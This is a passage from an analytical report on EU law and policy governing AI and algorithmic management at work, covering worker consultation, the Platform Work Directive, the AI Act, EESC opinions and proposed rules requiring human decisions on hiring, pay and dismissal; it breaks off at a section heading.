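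He next argues that the dismissal was an automated decision. The company answers that the manager decided. If the court finds that 40 seconds was too short for real reflection, Article 22 applies, and the company has to show that the dismissal falls under one of the exceptions. It would struggle to show that an automated decision was necessary when it employs a manager to make these decisions. Consent would not help much, since few employees feel free to refuse their employer. But if the log contains no viewing times and the manager testifies that she thought about the case, he may lose this point.

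He can still ask for an explanation under Article 86. A good explanation would include the system's count of 810 parcels and the fact that it would have made no proposal at 850. He could then use the loading lists to show that he had handled 900. If he were told only that his productivity was below standard, he would have to go back to court to get the figure.

The company is easy to hold answerable for the dismissal, because it ended his contract and cannot pass that responsibility on to the software firm. A claim against the firm would be much harder, because the scoring software may have worked as designed and lost wages alone do not count as damage under the Product Liability Directive. If a doctor diagnosed him with depression caused by losing the job, he could try to claim for that, but he would have to show that a defect in the software led to the illness.

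His most promising remedy is therefore a claim under ordinary national unfair dismissal law, which might get him compensation or, in some countries, his job back. In many countries the employer has to justify the dismissal, so he does not have to prove how the system works. He could also claim damages under the GDPR, but would have to show that the breach caused him to lose his job. If he had already received two warnings for lateness, the company would argue that it would have dismissed him anyway.

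The company may prefer to settle. He would then get some money, but unless somebody also checks the scanners, the rest of the night shift would keep losing one parcel in ten.

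## Protecting workers whose jobs change or disappear

An unfair dismissal claim can help a worker dismissed because of a false score, but it is much less useful to a worker replaced by software, because employers in Europe may generally dismiss people whose jobs no longer exist. European institutions and social partners have therefore looked for ways to help workers before dismissal, through training, consultation and collective agreements, and have sought funding to help them find new work afterwards.

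The human-in-command principle does little by itself to protect workers whose jobs change or disappear. If a company's directors decide to use a program for the work of 60 people, those people have no say in the decision unless another rule gives them one.

### The EESC's plan for a fair transition

The EESC adopted its opinion on AI and jobs on 19 September 2018 by 183 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. Franca Salis-Madinier was the rapporteur. The EESC's *L'intelligenza artificiale* (2018), the Italian edition of the opinion, notes that studies' estimates of the share of jobs under threat range from 9 to 54 per cent. Because the estimates varied so widely, the EESC concentrated on how companies and governments should handle any job losses.

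Earlier that year the Commission had proposed mainly education and training. The EESC supported this but thought it insufficient, partly because nobody knew which jobs would exist by the time the training ended. It also wanted companies to involve workers when introducing AI and to discuss coming changes early. If mass dismissals seemed unavoidable, it said, companies should first explore every alternative, such as retraining people or helping them start a business.

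The EESC was also concerned about the jobs that remain. It warned of "digital Taylorism", named after the engineer Frederick Taylor, who broke factory work into small, timed steps. For example, a home carer who has to follow the order and length of visits set on her phone still has a job, but uses much less of her own judgement than before.

For people who lose their work, the EESC wanted a European transition fund, which it hoped to build on the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. The existing fund helps pay for retraining and job searches after large restructurings. The Commission had proposed opening it to employees and self-employed people who lose their work because of digitalisation, and the EESC saw that as a first step. Lawmakers widened the fund in 2021, but a national government still has to apply. At least 200 people must normally have lost their work, so the 60 workers in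 the example above would not usually qualify.

The EESC also asked who would pay for welfare. Taxes on labour are Europe's main source of public revenue, so if machines replace many workers, governments may collect less just as more people need support. It asked the EU institutions to debate this problem and how to share the gains from digitalisation.

### What employers and unions agreed in 2020

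The European Social Partners' Framework Agreement on Digitalisation (2020), signed in June, covers public and private employers. It sets out a five-stage process in which management and workers' representatives explore a new technology together, assess its effects, agree on a strategy, take measures and review the results.

The agreement's most concrete promise is about training. If an employer asks a worker to take a course directly linked to the company's digital transformation, the employer pays for it, unless a collective agreement or national practice provides otherwise. The course should take place during working hours where possible, and the worker should be compensated if it does not. The clause applies only when the employer requests the training, so a clerk whom the company does not plan to keep gets nothing from it. The signatories also listed this promise under "measures to be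 considered".

The European Social Partners also made avoiding job losses an objective. They wanted companies to redesign jobs so that people could stay on in new roles, and to consult the workforce in good time. However, any change in how work is organised has to respect "employers' prerogatives". Unions therefore got a commitment to discuss how a company automates, but the company still decides whether to automate.

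One chapter, on AI and "the human in control principle", says that human control over machines "should be guaranteed in the workplace" and that companies should consider assessing risks such as cognitive fatigue and checking for wrong outputs. It does not specify which humans should have control. Under another chapter, workers can ask for human intervention or contest the decision when a company uses AI to recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss people. This could help a worker if a program rates them badly, but not if the directors decide to close their department.

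### Uneven results in the member states

The signatories' national members had three years to carry out the agreement. The third progress report (ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe, 2023) shows how much the results varied.

Germany had some of the firmest commitments. In 2021 the union ver.di and the federal government concluded a collective agreement with detailed steps for securing employment when digitalisation threatens someone's job or pay. The European text's influence on these commitments is hard to judge. The German organisations called the text an important source of guidance, but several of the agreements they listed, including a 2015 one on training, predate it.

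In Greece, the social partners annexed the text to the 2021 national collective agreement and promised an action plan, but according to the employers, the first meeting on the plan could not take place that year. Portuguese employers' organisations reported that they had sent the text to their members again. In Estonia, agreements on matters other than pay, working time and rest cannot be extended to all employees, so a deal on AI training would bind only the members of the organisations that signed it.

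Polish employers and unions jointly admitted that they had made little progress. All the unions supported a bill that would require companies to tell them the parameters and rules of algorithms that may affect working conditions or jobs, but employers were sceptical.

The entries for France, Spain and Sweden are blank, although members had promised to report. Unions and employers there may still have acted on the agreement, and Sweden was an associated partner in a joint project on it. On this evidence, the Framework Agreement had the most effect where unions and employers already negotiated regularly, and the least where workers had few other ways to raise their concerns.

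A later agreement, signed by unions and employers in central government in October 2022, covers a narrower group and includes a right to training, according to CESI's *EU social dialogue*.

### The EESC divides

By January 2025 the EESC was no longer nearly unanimous on AI and work. It adopted a second opinion by Salis-Madinier, on "pro-worker AI", by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions, according to the EESC press release. Members of the Employers' Group had proposed replacing the whole text with a counter-opinion, which was rejected by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions.

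The majority started from the view that the effects of AI on work are not predetermined. They depend on choices that a company makes when it introduces a system, so workers need influence at that point. The EESC's *Pro-worker AI* page lists what the majority wanted:

- an EU legal instrument to enforce social dialogue when companies deploy AI
- stronger rules on informing and consulting workers about high-risk systems
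- access for workers' representatives to data protection impact assessments
- wider use of the Platform Work Directive's rules on algorithmic management

The weakness of voluntary cooperation is that an employer who sees no advantage in talking can decline, as the record of the 2020 agreement illustrates. The AI Act does not fully solve this problem. The union federation industriAll Europe welcomed the duty to inform workers about high-risk AI, but regretted that lawmakers mentioned consultation only in a recital, which is part of the preamble and creates no duty. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit* calls for employers to be required to involve unions, with the possibility of negotiated solutions.

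Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, when the company may already have signed the contract. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Employers would lose little from a duty to consult if this result held more widely, but three firms in a country with a long tradition of works councils are not enough to show that it does.

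The employers agreed that AI "must always follow the human in command principle" in their counter-opinion, which the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out in full. But they argued that the AI Act already follows this principle and that other laws cover what it does not. Employers have to assess health and safety risks, respect data protection and equality law, and consult workers on decisions likely to change work organisation substantially. The employers wanted authorities to enforce these laws before anyone wrote new ones. According to BIA's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*, Stefano Mallia, the president of the Employers' Group, said there was "no need for additional legislation".

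The employers also pointed to slow productivity growth in the euro area, where output per hour worked rose by 0.9 per cent between the pandemic and mid-2024, compared with 6.7 per cent in the United States. They argued that a company that adopts new technology more slowly than its competitors may eventually have to dismiss people as well, and that small firms have few staff to spare for paperwork. They particularly opposed applying the platform rules to every company, because lawmakers had designed those rules for businesses that manage people through an app.

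The employers are right that workers already have some say. The EU has had a general directive on informing and consulting employees since 2002, and the majority wanted to strengthen it. Other parts of the employers' case are weaker. The 116 pieces of legislation they counted cover the EU's whole digital agenda, much of which has little to do with jobs. According to the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), Sophia Reisecker objected in the plenary debate that the counter-opinion praised social dialogue without giving practical examples of it.

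Later events also weakened the claim that existing law was enough. In January 2025 the employers warned against changing the rules before they had taken effect. Eighteen months later the Digital Omnibus on AI changed them by postponing the duties for high-risk systems and loosening the duty on AI literacy. The counter-opinion had cited both as protection workers already had.

Both sides invoked human control, so the principle could not settle their dispute. The employers considered it enough for a company's managers to decide, within the law, how to use AI. The majority wanted the people who work with the system, or lose their jobs to it, to take part in that decision.

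### What the figures can and cannot show

In the debate, the employer Mira-Maria Danisman complained that there was too little data on AI in European workplaces. The EESC had made much the same complaint in 2018. The counter-opinion contains several figures, but none measures how many jobs AI has removed in Europe.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent of EU enterprises used AI, and 30.4 per cent of large ones | Eurostat, for 2023 | Shows use, not what happened to jobs |
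| 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, and about half of these may suffer | International Monetary Fund | An exposed job may change without disappearing |
| Employment will grow by a net 78 million jobs by 2030 | World Economic Forum | A worldwide forecast that covers other causes besides AI |
| About 80 per cent of AI users in finance and manufacturing said it had improved their performance | OECD survey | Leaves out people who had already lost their jobs |

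The forecast of 78 million extra jobs is the easiest to misread because it is a net figure. If an economy loses 10 million jobs and gains 12 million, the net gain is 2 million, but 10 million people have to find other work. The new jobs may be in another country or require skills these people lack. All these figures date from January 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

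The joint report of 2023 offers only rough indications about training. In Austria, 17,400 people took part in courses on electronics and digital technology under an employment programme that began in 2020. In Bulgaria, a study of 165 enterprises and other organisations found that 66 per cent of enterprises planned new training in digital skills. Neither figure is specifically about AI, and neither shows whether training helped anyone keep a job, since the first is a count of participants and the second covers only planned training.

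### The opinion of March 2026

The EESC returned to the subject at the request of Cyprus, which held the Council presidency. On 18 March 2026 it adopted an opinion by Nicoletta Merlo, with 157 votes for, 77 against and 10 abstentions. The majority was larger than in 2025, and the text made more concessions to employers. According to the Spanish edition, the EESC's *Calidad del empleo y de las condiciones de trabajo* (2026), members accepted that existing law contains safeguards. They wanted the Commission to assess that law before proposing new rules, and to avoid overlap.

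They still asked for more than the employers had offered in 2025. Companies should give workers and their representatives clear information before introducing an AI system or substantially changing it. They should also have to assess the impact of an algorithmic management system before using it, with the full participation of workers' representatives. The EESC also supported extending the platform rules on algorithmic management to all workers, with adjustments.

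One amendment, rejected by 128 votes to 99 with 11 abstentions, would have replaced the sentence on extending the platform rules with one on the importance of "human control". Such a statement would give workers little to act on, whereas they can invoke the platform rules' right to human review.

The opinion also describes agreements that unions have won at individual companies. Some prohibit employers from using the data they collect to discipline or dismiss people, and others prohibit them from using data to train AI systems that would replace human labour. The second kind could matter a great deal to a translator who corrects a program's drafts, because her corrections may be used to train the program to do her job.

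The Commission may take up some of these demands in its planned Quality Jobs Act, but governments are divided. Agence Europe's *Quality jobs member states split on need for a new initiative* reports doubts from Belgium, Sweden, Estonia and Germany.

### Whether workers can stop an automation plan

Suppose an insurer with 300 employees at one site plans to let an AI system handle claims for damaged cars, and to dismiss 60 clerks. The main European texts would give the clerks the following:

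| Text | To be told | To be heard | To be retrained | To refuse or stop the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Only about high-risk systems used on them | No | Only support for AI literacy | No |
| Information and consultation directive (2002) | Yes | Yes, with a view to agreement | No | No |
| Collective redundancies directive (1998) | Yes | Yes, with a view to agreement | The talks must cover it | No, but dismissals normally wait 30 days |
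| Health and safety directive (1989) | About effects on health and safety | On the same effects | On safety only | Only to leave serious and imminent danger |
| Framework Agreement (2020) | Yes, as a commitment | Yes, as a commitment | If the employer asks for it | No |

The AI Act does little for insurance clerks who will lose their jobs to software that settles claims for damaged cars. Because the software does not recruit, evaluate or manage workers, the Act does not require the insurer to tell the clerks about it. Once the high-risk rules apply, the insurer would have to inform them if it bought a program to measure how fast they type.

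The two consultation directives are more useful. They require the insurer to discuss the plan with the clerks' representatives and try to reach an agreement. Because the insurer wants to dismiss so many people, the talks must also cover ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals and to retrain or redeploy those affected. If the two sides cannot agree, the insurer may still go ahead, though the clerks will have gained some time and perhaps a better offer.

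The health and safety directive comes closest to giving an individual a right to refuse. Under it, a worker who leaves her post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not be penalised for it. This protects someone working next to a malfunctioning robot, but it does not cover losing a job to software.

None of these texts lets workers veto an automation plan, and the majority's 2025 demands did not include a veto. National law sometimes gives workers more power. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the claims software records what each clerk does, the council can delay its introduction. The council cannot stop the company from cutting the 60 jobs, but it can usually force the company to negotiate a social plan with severance pay.

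In France, a court can suspend a project if the company has not consulted its works council properly. A court in Nanterre did so in February 2025, when a company had started using AI tools before the consultation was over. Once the consultation ends, though, the company can proceed even if the council objects.

A collective agreement can provide protections that the European texts do not, including a promise not to dismiss anyone for several years. The insurer must be willing to sign it, which depends largely on how strong the union is. Sixty clerks with a strong union might keep their jobs for that time and retrain while still on the payroll. Without a union, they might get a few meetings, a 30-day delay and the severance pay their national law provides.

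## Who decides on hiring, pay and dismissal

European law has begun to reserve some decisions about workers for people, though it gives workers no veto over an automation plan. In 2017 the EESC wanted Europe to settle which decisions machines may make. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, but allows exceptions. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps, allowing only a human to suspend or dismiss them, without exception.

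The rule does not protect most workers, because they do not work through apps. The European Parliament has asked for similar rules for every employer, and the Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may include some of them.

### Data that platforms may not use

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) applies to "digital labour platforms". These are companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

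Most of the chapter on algorithmic management protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. It covers systems that take "or support" significant decisions, whether or not they use AI. A fixed rule that blocks every courier with a rating below 4.5 would be covered, although it probably falls outside the AI Act.

Platforms may not use such systems to:

- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state
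- process private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives
- collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, for example by joining a union
- infer ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation
- identify someone by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan, with a database of people

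The bans apply from the start of recruitment, and a worker's consent does not lift them.

However, a ban on using certain data cannot prevent every unfair result. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A system can do this without any data on why riders were absent. Somebody has to examine how the system's decisions affect different groups of riders to discover the problem.

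### Evaluation at least every two years

The directive therefore requires platforms to oversee their systems and, at least every two years, to evaluate with workers' representatives how individual decisions affect workers. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing or abandoning the system.

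The platform must employ enough people for this work, with the competence, training and authority to override the system. The AI Act has similar requirements for overseers. But the European Parliament and Council also protected the platforms' overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job, and Article 26 of the AI Act has no such protection. An overseer who often overrides the system takes up her employer's time, so this protection could affect how often she dares to do it.

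Two years is a long interval in a business where workers change often. A rider who works for eight months may leave before anyone evaluates the system that assigned her shifts.

### The decisions a human must take

Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's contract or account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". It does not list hiring, pay or the allocation of jobs. Courts may have to decide whether "equivalent detriment" covers an algorithm that leaves a courier's account open but offers her almost no deliveries.

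Wrongful suspensions seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of these were later cleared, so about 15 of every 100 workers surveyed would have lost access to their income without having done anything wrong. The figures rely on workers' own accounts and come from outside Europe, so the European rate may be quite different.

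### Explanation, review and their time limits

Platform workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, including decisions on pay and jobs. The platform must name a contact person with the authority to discuss the facts and reasons. For the most serious decisions, it must give written reasons without being asked.

| What the platform owes | Time limit |
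|---|---|
| An oral or written explanation | Without undue delay |
| Written reasons for suspending an account, refusing payment or a similar decision | At the latest, the day the decision takes effect |
| A written, substantiated reply to a request for review | Two weeks after receiving the request |
| Correction of a decision that infringed the person's rights | Two weeks after the adoption of the decision |

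The last two limits can conflict. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply. Read literally, the directive requires the platform to correct a wrongful suspension by 15 March, nine days before it has to tell him whether the suspension was wrongful. A national law could avoid the problem by counting the correction period from the end of the review.

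If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. The article, titled "Human review", does not bar the person who made the original decision from reviewing it.

A driver who goes to court is also better placed than most dismissed employees who challenge a software-based decision, because the court must be able to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. Data protection authorities can fine platforms up to the GDPR's higher limit for breaching the rules on data, oversight and review. That limit is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

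Platforms must also consult their employees' representatives about decisions likely to introduce new systems or substantially change how systems are used. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate. Platforms must not use their systems in ways that put undue pressure on employees, which could rule out delivery times that riders can meet only by running red lights.

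### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten more had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

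In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected the key provisions of the Czech draft to take effect on 1 January 2027. Germany is further behind. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), the federal government confirmed in May that it was drafting a law, with no plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli found on 1 December that Germany was among eight countries that had still not published a draft. France's labour minister had already said that the country would miss the deadline.

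The delay matters in practice because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A courier in Berlin cannot yet invoke Article 10(5) against an app that suspends her automatically, although she still has her rights under the GDPR. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late.

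Countries that implement the directive late may also pass weak laws. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports unions' warnings that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The directive does not allow governments to use it as a reason for reducing protection, but they can usually give another reason. *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the debate in Germany has increasingly narrowed to the legal classification of workers, which determines whether a courier gets sick pay and a minimum wage. As a result, lawmakers may give less attention to the rules on suspension and review, which also protect the self-employed.

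### What the AI Act adds for everyone else

For workers outside the platforms, the main AI-specific rules are in the AI Act. Its list of high-risk uses covers AI systems for recruitment, such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems that decide on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate people at work, or allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits.

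The last condition leaves a gap because it excludes software that gives the night shift to whoever is available. Software that learns which workers rarely complain and gives them the worst shifts is covered, since it allocates tasks by personal traits.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers, before using a high-risk system at the workplace, that the workers will be subject to it. It does not require employers to explain how the system works. Platforms must disclose much more under the Platform Work Directive, including the main parameters that the system takes into account and their relative importance. A courier would learn, for example, that punctuality counts twice as much as customer ratings, while a warehouse worker might learn only that an AI system evaluates his performance.

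Many employers do not give workers even basic notice. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports that fewer than half of people in work say their employer informed them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18 per cent received a detailed explanation. More than half of employers and managers say they informed their staff, but some managers may be counting notices in the staff handbook that nobody read.

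Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the AI Act does not reserve any employment decision for a human. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so software may reject an applicant if a person can monitor and override it and Article 22 of the GDPR allows the decision. The oversight duty will not apply until December 2027, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, already applies.

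### How many people work under such systems

Parliament's resolution cites the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, in which 26.5 per cent of workers in the EU said that a computer program monitored their performance and 27.4 per cent said that a computer system allocated their tasks. These figures probably include much software that the AI Act does not cover, such as programs that count calls. They may also omit workers who do not know that software evaluates them.

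Estimates of the share of companies that use at least one form of algorithmic management vary far more, and the resolution gives a range from one quarter to 80 per cent. A range that wide suggests that researchers are counting different things. A definition that includes shared calendars that assign shifts, for example, would cover nearly every large firm.

An OECD survey of managers adds some detail on what they think of the software. It covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in countries including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). Parliament reports that 60 per cent of them believed algorithmic management improved their own decisions. Yet nearly two thirds had some concern about the tools they used:

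| Concern | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision | 28 per cent |
| Unable to follow the logic of the system's decisions or recommendations | 27 per cent |
| Inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health | 27 per cent |

The second figure is particularly important for human oversight because a manager who cannot follow a recommendation can still approve it but has little basis for rejecting it. The 60 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because managers were judging their own decisions and the survey did not include the people affected.

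The resolution misreports at least one number, attributing the World Economic Forum's forecast of 78 million extra jobs to AI alone.

### Parliament's request for a law

The European Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. In an annex, it recommended a law that would cover every worker and employer in the EU. The law would use the Platform Work Directive's definition of automated systems, so it would also apply to software that is not AI.

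Parliament extended the list of decisions that a human must always take. In the table, "human oversight" means that software may make the decision as long as someone can monitor and override it. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions also apply.

| Decision | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Parliament's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Software may decide, but applicants must know beforehand | Human oversight | A human decides |
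| Tasks and shifts | Software may decide; the worker can ask for a review | Human oversight, if allocation depends on behaviour or traits | Software may decide; the worker can ask for a review |
| Changes in pay | Software may decide; the worker can ask for a review | Human oversight | A human decides |
| Disciplinary action | A human decides, if it is as serious as a suspension | Human oversight | A human decides |
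| Dismissal | A human decides | Human oversight | A human decides |

It is unclear whether the rule on hiring covers rejections. The annex refers to decisions "concerning the initiation or termination of employment", which could include a decision not to employ someone. If so, an employer with 2,000 applications for one job would need a person to make all 1,999 rejections. On a narrower reading, software could reject all but five applicants, and a person would choose among those five. An applicant whose CV the software misread would then have little protection.

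The annex would also require employers to consult workers about introducing a system that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time. Existing law requires consultation if a decision is likely to change work organisation substantially, so employers can argue that a new program is a minor update.

Workers or their representatives could ask for a review of the whole system if they had a justified concern about bias, faults or a danger to health. Such a review could uncover problems that do not show in any single case. In other respects the annex is looser than the Platform Work Directive. It requires explanations "in reasonable time", but sets no two-week limit for a review and does not require an evaluation every two years.

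The annex's list of prohibited data is broader, sometimes perhaps by accident. Platforms may not identify people by searching a biometric database, whereas the annex would prohibit any processing of workers' biometric data. Taken literally, that would ban a fingerprint lock on a medicine cabinet.

### Does the resolution ask for binding law?

The final text still asks for binding law, subject to conditions, although press reports have questioned this. Paragraph 27 calls on the Commission to submit "a proposal on algorithmic management in the workplace", and the treaty articles it names leave little doubt that this means a proposal for binding law. Parliament wanted the proposal to rest mainly on Article 153(2)(b) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU set minimum requirements for working conditions through directives. The preamble to the Platform Work Directive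 cites the same articles. A recommendation or code of conduct would not need this legal basis, and it could not create the prohibitions and enforceable workers' rights that the annex requires.

The doubts are understandable, because the resolution never calls the requested law a directive. The Commission is first to carry out an impact assessment, covering competitiveness and small firms, and take account of the results. Under the annex's opening sentence, its recommendations apply only "if the Commission" submits a proposal. Members also wanted the proposal to fill gaps in existing law without duplicating it. This caution may have helped win votes, and it gives the Commission grounds for proposing less than the annex asks for.

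Parliament cannot force the Commission to act, because Article 225 of the treaty allows the Commission to decline Parliament's requests if it gives its reasons.

### From the Commission's reply to leaked drafts

The Commission replied to Parliament in March 2026. The treaties require the Commission to consult the social partners twice before it proposes a law on working conditions, first on the possible direction of EU action and then on the content of a proposal. It opens the second phase only if it considers EU action advisable. It opened the second phase for the Quality Jobs Act on 20 July 2026, which was a stronger sign of its intentions than the resolution had been.

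As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not published a proposal, and only drafts had leaked. The official date at that time was 15 December, according to *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can still change the text before adopting it.

A leaked draft would ban algorithms from dismissing workers and outlaw emotion tracking, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). Unions could request reviews of flawed systems, and there would be compensation for harm. The draft therefore takes up at least two of Parliament's ideas. It also includes an EU-wide right to disconnect, or to be unreachable outside working hours.

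The drafts would also ban employers from using AI to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their cognitive state from brain data, such as readings from a headset that measures electrical activity in the brain. Governments could allow exceptions for specific purposes set out in national law. Stanciuc reports that these could include helping workers with disabilities and tracking stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk settings.

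There is a case for the safety exception because a tired crane operator can kill someone. But a headset that detects tiredness also produces data on how well someone concentrates. An employer that keeps this data could use it to compare workers' productivity, which the ban is meant to prevent. A rule that the device may trigger an alarm but not store the readings would reduce this risk.

The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, lawmakers adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to put it into national law. If the Quality Jobs Act also took five years after publication, it would not protect most workers until the end of 2031.

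### Whether Europe needs another law

Aloisi and De Stefano argue for a new law mainly because the existing ones leave gaps. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms, and the AI Act doesn't cover systems outside its definition of AI. A system can also comply with the GDPR while imposing unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. For example, an employer may process all data lawfully and still expect a cleaner to finish a hotel room in 12 minutes.

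The proposed rights would apply in every sector, whatever the technology. Employers would have to assess a system's risks before introducing it and for as long as they use it, and suspend it if it is harmful. Workers would get independent human review. Employers would remain responsible for software they buy, and vendors would also be responsible for flawed products. Making vendors responsible would help the dismissed packer from the earlier example, whose claim against the software firm was weak.

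A cited Eurofound study associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This suggests that monitoring harms people but does not establish it, since employers may more closely monitor jobs that were already stressful.

They also cite an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps". Of these, 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management, and 36 per cent said they were already monitoring performance with such tools. These figures suggest that the practice extends beyond delivery apps and a few large warehouses.

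Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, and other employers' organisations oppose a new law. Employers made much the same case in the EESC's dispute over "pro-worker AI", arguing that authorities should enforce existing rules first. Their argument has since gained some force. Only four countries met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can know how well either works. Existing law can also have serious consequences for employers. Before the directive's deadline had passed, Dutch authorities had already fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

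The burden on small firms is also a reasonable concern. Parliament noted that 64 per cent of small and medium-sized enterprises see regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem. A definition that includes any software that "supports" a decision could cover a simple program that a bakery uses to plan shifts. Parliament wanted the burden to depend on the employer's size and the level of risk, but its annex does not exempt such a business.

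The employers' objection about duplication is strongest for high-risk AI systems, where a second set of oversight rules could overlap with the AI Act. It is much weaker for ordinary software. Waiting for the AI Act will not produce evidence about a scoring program that the Act does not cover.

Aloisi and De Stefano also want unions to be able to bargain over the introduction and design of systems. Their main evidence that involving workers need not harm productivity is the OECD experiment in three German firms, where job quality improved and the firms kept their productivity gains.

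But the experiment was about consultation, in which the employer listens and then decides, whereas collective bargaining can end in a binding agreement or a strike. The result therefore supports Parliament's proposal on consultation better than it supports Aloisi and De Stefano's broader demand. Even for consultation, the result may not hold widely, because a firm that agrees to take part may be more willing than most to listen to its staff.

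### What the warehouse would owe its workers

The warehouse with 400 workers is not a digital labour platform, so it has no duties to its own staff under the Platform Work Directive, even in countries that have implemented it. The table compares its main duties under current law with those it would have if Parliament's recommendations became law.

| Question | In December 2026 | Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply | Under Parliament's recommendations |
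|---|---|---|---|
| Must workers know about the system? | Yes, how the company uses their personal data | Also that they will be subject to a high-risk AI system | Also its purpose, its effects on their work and who oversees it |
| Must the company consult their representatives? | If the system is likely to change work organisation substantially | The same | Yes |
| Can software dismiss someone? | Only under an exception in the GDPR | The same, with human oversight | No |
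| Can a worker get an explanation? | Of significant decisions that software takes alone | Also of significant decisions based on the system's output | Of any decision on the essential aspects of the job that the system took or substantially supported, with a right to ask for a review |

The duties in the third column may not apply until after December 2027, because the AI Act's exemption for older models would also free the warehouse from having to notify its workers.

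The right to ask for a review of the whole system would matter most on the night shift, where faulty scanners miss one parcel in ten. Each dismissed worker now has to challenge his own score. Under Parliament's recommendations, the workers' representatives could point out that the whole shift slowed down in the same week and ask the company to examine the system. The leaked draft of the Quality Jobs Act would give unions a similar right.

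The rule on pay would be harder to apply. Suppose the company pays a weekly bonus based on the score. If a human has to decide every change in pay, the manager has to approve up to 400 bonuses a week. At six minutes each, that would take 40 hours and leave no time to review the proposed warnings and dismissals. The company could argue that a human made the decision when the directors set the formula, and that the software only does the arithmetic. The annex does not settle whether that would be enough.

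Some workers may already have stronger rights than their colleagues. Suppose the company takes on 30 extra packers before Christmas through a staffing app that meets the definition of a platform. In Italy or Slovakia, only a human may decide to block one of these packers because of a low score, and the app company must give the packer written reasons by the day the block takes effect. A permanent employee doing the same work has no right to written reasons under the Platform Work Directive.

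## The case that human control is largely symbolic

A rule that only a human may dismiss a worker does not protect workers if the human approves whatever the software proposes. Some critics see this weakness throughout European policy on AI. They oppose letting machines decide alone, but they argue that the EU relies on human supervisors who usually cannot do the job and whose presence makes automation look safer than it is.

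### Working back from the solution

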